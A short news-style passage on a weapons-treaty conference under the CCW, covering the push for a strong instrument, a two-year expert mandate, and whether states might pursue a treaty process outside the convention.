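Nakamitsu urged governments to start work the following Monday and aim for the strongest possible instrument. Accounts of the conference do not include dates for the experts' 2027 meetings.

Some observers and former military officials said states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW, according to InfoCom. No government appears to have announced such a process in the days after the conference.

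The seven states that wanted a treaty within a year would be natural candidates to start one, but all seven belong to the CCW and none blocked the two-year mandate. They can also raise the subject again in the First Committee in October 2027, when they should know whether the experts have begun to write an instrument or are still arguing about what "elaborate" means.
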